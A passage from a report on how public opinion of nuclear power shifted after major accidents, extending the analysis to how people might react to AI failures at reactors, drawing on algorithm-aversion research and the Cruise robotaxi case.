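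Reactions abroad cast doubt on the fourth step in the chain. Resources for the Future's *The Accident Heard Around the World* reports sizeable increases in opposition in Canada and Sweden, but very little change in Japan and West Germany. In France, only 13% agreed that their country was immune from such an accident, and 76% thought the accident serious or catastrophic. French opposition to nuclear power nevertheless continued to fall, so people can accept that a failure could happen at home and still support nuclear power.

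### Chernobyl: bigger effects where more fallout landed

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, opposition to nuclear power rose in all eleven countries compared in *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988). It rose by 6 points in the United States, 12 in France and about 30 in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia. The increase was larger where people received a higher radiation dose from the fallout, with a correlation of 0.82. A year later, almost half of the increase remained, and the correlation with dose was still 0.79.

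Hohenemser and Renn took this as a sign that the public had judged the danger fairly accurately. That may be too generous, because governments in the more contaminated countries also did more to protect people, for example by restricting milk, and these measures alone could have raised concern. The pattern still shows that people were reacting to more than a frightening story everyone had heard.

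Renn reports in *Public responses to Chernobyl* that 52% of West Germans favoured their country's nuclear programme in 1982 and 29% did shortly after the accident. Support later recovered by about 10 points. In Britain, support for building more nuclear power fell from 34% in March 1986 to 18% in May.

A survey of 1,965 West Germans found that only 15% were convinced that the fallout would harm their own health, but more than 70% wanted to ban nuclear energy or at least freeze it. Renn argues that contradictory official advice had left people confused and angry, and that they directed some of this anger at nuclear power. For example, milk that was legal to sell in Switzerland would have been banned in Germany.

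Renn also explains why some countries recovered faster. People who have already taken a side in a long national debate tend to keep to it, while undecided people may turn against nuclear power after an accident and stay opposed. Up to 30% of respondents in Greece and Yugoslavia had no opinion before Chernobyl, and opposition there rose steeply afterward.

Most of these polls questioned different people each time. *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (Verplanken, 1989) followed the same group of Dutch citizens from two months before the accident to nineteen months after it. Their attitudes became more hostile, softened within six months, and then became more hostile than ever by the end of 1987. So a recovery can reverse, and a poll taken six months after an accident may miss the lasting effect. People's own accounts of how their views had changed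 matched the measured change only weakly.

### Fukushima: polls that relied on memory

The mismatch in the Dutch study matters for the most widely quoted figures on Fukushima. WIN-Gallup International's *Global Snap Poll on Tsunami in Japan* (2011) covered 47 countries, but all the interviews took place after the accident, so the interviewers apparently had to ask people what they had thought before it. Together Magazine, in an article with some muddled numbers, puts support at 57% before and 49% after. NucNet's *Public Opinion Influenced By Fukushima Daiichi Says Global Survey* (2011) has the same weakness. It reports that 66% of opponents in South Korea, but only 10% in Sweden, said the accident had turned them against nuclear energy.

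Comparisons over time are more reliable. Gallup's *Americans Still Favor Nuclear Power a Year After Fukushima* (2012) reports that 57% of Americans favoured nuclear energy both in early March 2011, just before the accident, and in March 2012. The two polls would not show a temporary fall between those dates. GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011), based on a survey of 23,231 people in 23 countries, also reports little effect in Britain and the United States.

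Ipsos (2011) questioned 18,787 adults in 24 countries about a month after the Fukushima accident. NS Energy reports that 38% supported nuclear power and that support rose to 45% in the next such poll. Recovery took far longer in Japan, where the newspaper Asahi Shimbun first found a majority for restarting idle reactors in February 2023, almost twelve years after the accident.

| Accident and place | Measure | Before | Soon after | Later |
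|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, United States (Resources for the Future) | Lead of those who favour more plants | 26 points | 1 point | 12 points after nine months |
| Chernobyl, West Germany (Renn) | Favour the national programme | 52% (1982) | 29% | Just under 39% |
| Chernobyl, Yugoslavia (Hohenemser and Renn) | Oppose nuclear power | 42% | 78% after three months | 66% after a year |
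| Fukushima, United States (Gallup) | Favour nuclear energy | 57% | Not measured | 57% after a year |
| Fukushima, 24 countries (NS Energy) | Support nuclear power | Not measured | 38% | 45% in the next poll |

The questions differ between rows, so the rows can't be used to rank the accidents. They do show that a fall of 20 points or more is possible, and that such a fall may not last.

### Opinion also moves when nothing has failed

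The largest recent swings in US opinion on nuclear energy did not follow an accident. In March 2016, 54% of Americans opposed it, up from 43% a year earlier. This was the first majority opposed since Gallup began asking in 1994 (Common Dreams, 2016). Gallup (2019) found an even split, and Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* reported 61% in favour in March 2025. Energy prices may be one influence, since fuel was cheap in early 2016. Bisconti Research (2026) finds that the more serious people think the country's energy problems are, the more they favour nuclear energy.

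Researchers disagree about how Chernobyl affected American opinion of nuclear power. In IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, an analysis of 26 years of polls attributes little to the accident and links much of the growing opposition of the early 1980s to the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe. The American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* says Chernobyl turned an ambivalent public into a firmly opposed one. Polling trends alone cannot resolve the disagreement, because several things were changing at the same time.

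Recent surveys show favourable opinion of nuclear power almost everywhere it has been polled, though the exact level depends on the pollster. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) found 59% of US adults in favour of more plants, up from 43% in 2020. Bisconti's *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2025) put support for nuclear energy at 72%, eleven points above Gallup's figure for a nearly identical question. That gap is larger than the change in opposition that Chernobyl produced in the United States, so a pollster's results can safely be compared only with that pollster's earlier ones.

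People who support nuclear power in general may still oppose a plant nearby. Gallup (2026) found that 45% of Americans would favour a nuclear plant in their area, up from 34% in 2001, and 53% would oppose it, down from 63%. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), a survey of 1,133 people, reports that concerns about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018, but in Pew's survey, safety was the most common reason that opponents gave (44%).

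Poland has changed most, though Renn had expected Chernobyl's effect to be among the strongest and most lasting there. Diena.lt's *Apklausa* reports that about 80% of 2,000 Poles surveyed in late 2025 had no objection to a nuclear plant near their home, and that support for building one has been above 90% since 2023. The Polish government, which plans to build the plant, presented these results. In Estonia, 71% of residents supported continuing preparations for a plant, according to a poll reported in Estonian World's *Poll* (2026) and commissioned by a company that promotes nuclear energy. Sponsors can influence the questions, but hardly enough to produce majorities this large.

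### Germany's phase-out: when policy outlasts opinion

In Poland, too, a decision has outlasted the public opinion that led to it. The country was building its first nuclear plant, at Żarnowiec, when the Chernobyl reactor exploded. Protests followed, a large majority voted against the plant in a local referendum, and the government cancelled it in 1990. Polish opinion has since reversed, but the country still has no operating nuclear power station.

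Germany closed working reactors after the accident at Fukushima in March 2011. A 2002 law had already limited the reactors' remaining life, but in late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended their lives by an average of twelve years. Within days of the accident, she suspended the extension and had the oldest reactors taken off the grid. On 30 June, parliament voted by a large majority to close the rest in stages by the end of 2022.

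Germany's decision was a response to a signal in Kasperson's sense. The country's Reactor Safety Commission reviewed the plants that spring and found them better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. Merkel explained the decision by saying that an accident in a country as highly developed as Japan had changed her view of the remaining risk. But German opposition to nuclear power predated Fukushima. Chernobyl's fallout, decades of protest and the 2002 law had prepared the decision, and an important state election was two weeks away. In Britain and the United States, the same accident led to safety reviews and modifications, and most plants stayed open.

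The last three German reactors closed on 15 April 2023, a few months later than planned because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59% of Germans thought the closure was wrong and 34% thought it was right. Public opinion had turned, but the owners had already planned for closure, let staff go and stopped ordering fuel. Dismantling has since made it harder each year to restart the reactors.

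Even so, an accident's effect is easily overstated. The Los Angeles Times (1987) cited a Worldwatch Institute report that Austria, Sweden and the Philippines had abandoned nuclear power since Chernobyl. But Austrians had already voted in 1978 against starting their only plant, and Swedes had voted for a phase-out in 1980. Sweden later dropped that policy and still runs reactors, which shows that a political decision can be reversed as long as the plants exist.

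### Does a machine's error cost more trust than a person's?

No AI failure at a nuclear plant is publicly known, and no widely reported poll has measured how people would react to one. Any prediction of their reaction therefore relies on analogies with other machines and industries.

*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, is the best-known evidence that people judge machines more harshly than they judge other people. In five experiments, participants made forecasts, for example of how well business students would do, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, and some first saw how the model had performed, including its errors. Those who had seen the errors were less likely to choose the model, even when they had also seen that the person did worse. Seeing mistakes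 also reduced participants' confidence in the model more than it reduced their confidence in the person.

By contrast, *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, found that people generally gave more weight to identical advice when told it came from an algorithm rather than from other people, although experienced forecasters did not. The two findings are compatible because most of the participants in the 2019 study had not seen the algorithm fail. People may start with more confidence in a machine than in a person but lose it faster after a failure.

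How far the loss of trust spreads matters even more for a nuclear plant. In thirteen experiments on government services such as benefit payments, Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung (2022) found that people who heard of an error by one AI system expected errors from other AI systems. They generalised less from one official's error to other officials. With AI in reactors, this inference could be correct. If twenty plants use the same leak detector and it misses a leak at one plant, it would probably miss a similar leak at the others. An operator's mistake at one plant is weaker evidence about crews elsewhere.

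Participants in these experiments risked small bonuses or read short descriptions. None of the experiments involved radiation, an evacuation or a company under suspicion. The results suggest the direction of an effect, but they can't be used to estimate how much an AI error at a reactor would reduce public support.

### The Cruise collision and what the company left out

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and steered the taxi towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

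At first Cruise emphasised the human driver's part in the collision. Its staff met officials the next day and played them a video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said that it had seen only the part up to the first stop and had learned about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

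In January 2024, a law firm hired by Cruise reported that staff had tried to show the whole video but a poor internet connection had interfered. The staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise later admitted in a criminal case that it had given federal investigators a false report.

The regulator cited both the collision and the missing information, so their effects can't be separated. But people also objected to withheld information after nuclear accidents. Consistent majorities of Americans accused the owner of Three Mile Island of concealing the danger, according to Resources for the Future, and after Chernobyl 63% of French people thought their government was not telling the truth. In Slovic's study, a cover-up also ranks among the events most damaging to trust.

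The fourth step of the chain largely did not happen. Cruise's main competitor, Waymo, kept its permits, and in March 2024 California allowed it to expand. In annual surveys by the motoring organisation AAA, 68% of US drivers were afraid of fully self-driving cars in early 2023 and 66% in early 2024. The collision may have changed few minds because fear was already so high. People may also have blamed Cruise's conduct more than the technology. They may be less likely to separate a nuclear company's conduct from the technology, because many people know reactors mainly through accidents and could not tell one owner from another.

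### Does a person in charge protect trust, or take the blame?

A human final check can protect trust by preventing failures. If a crew caught nine out of ten errors by an AI system before they had any visible effect, the public would hear of a tenth as many. This would protect trust unless people reacted more than ten times as strongly to each remaining failure, in which both the machine and the crew had been wrong. The benefit depends on the crew's actual catch rate, which nobody has measured for AI in a control room.

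Having a human operator does not seem to limit the loss of public trust after a failure. After the Three Mile Island accident, the press and officials blamed the operators, but most people did not see the accident as a freak event, and support for new plants fell. Blaming the operators shifted fault within the industry without persuading the public that other plants were different.

Human oversight may protect the machine's reputation. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about crashes of cars in which a human and an automated system shared control. Participants blamed the human more when both had made a mistake. If people judge reactors similarly, an operator who fails to correct an AI system could draw blame away from the company that supplied it, as in Elish's "moral crumple zone". The fault might then remain in the software at other plants.

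Slovic's one strongly reassuring event was the creation of a citizens' board that could shut the plant down and did not work for its owner, which suggests that a check with both power and independence might earn trust. A control room crew can also shut the plant down, but it works for the owner, and the public rarely sees it use its power. An owner could make the crew's role more visible by publishing how often operators overrode the AI system, how often they were right and which errors they missed. That would give critics a steady supply of small failures to cite, and on Kasperson's account the amount of such news could itself raise concern. Keeping the errors secret is riskier, though, as Cruise found.

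In a follow-up study, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were much more willing to rely on an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and that how much they could adjust them made little difference. The participants were users of the model, not members of the public, but the same may hold for people who are told that an operator has the last word. That would make it risky to win acceptance this way, because a nominal final check would reassure people as much as a real one until an investigation found, for example, that the operator had only twenty seconds to act and a display that showed "normal".

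Researchers could test much of this without waiting for an accident. They could describe the same reactor failure to several groups, attributing it to an operator, an AI system, or an AI system whose decision an operator had approved. They could also vary whether the owner disclosed the failure immediately. Comparing the groups' trust in that plant and in others would show whether the operator's approval limits the loss of trust or only changes who gets the blame.
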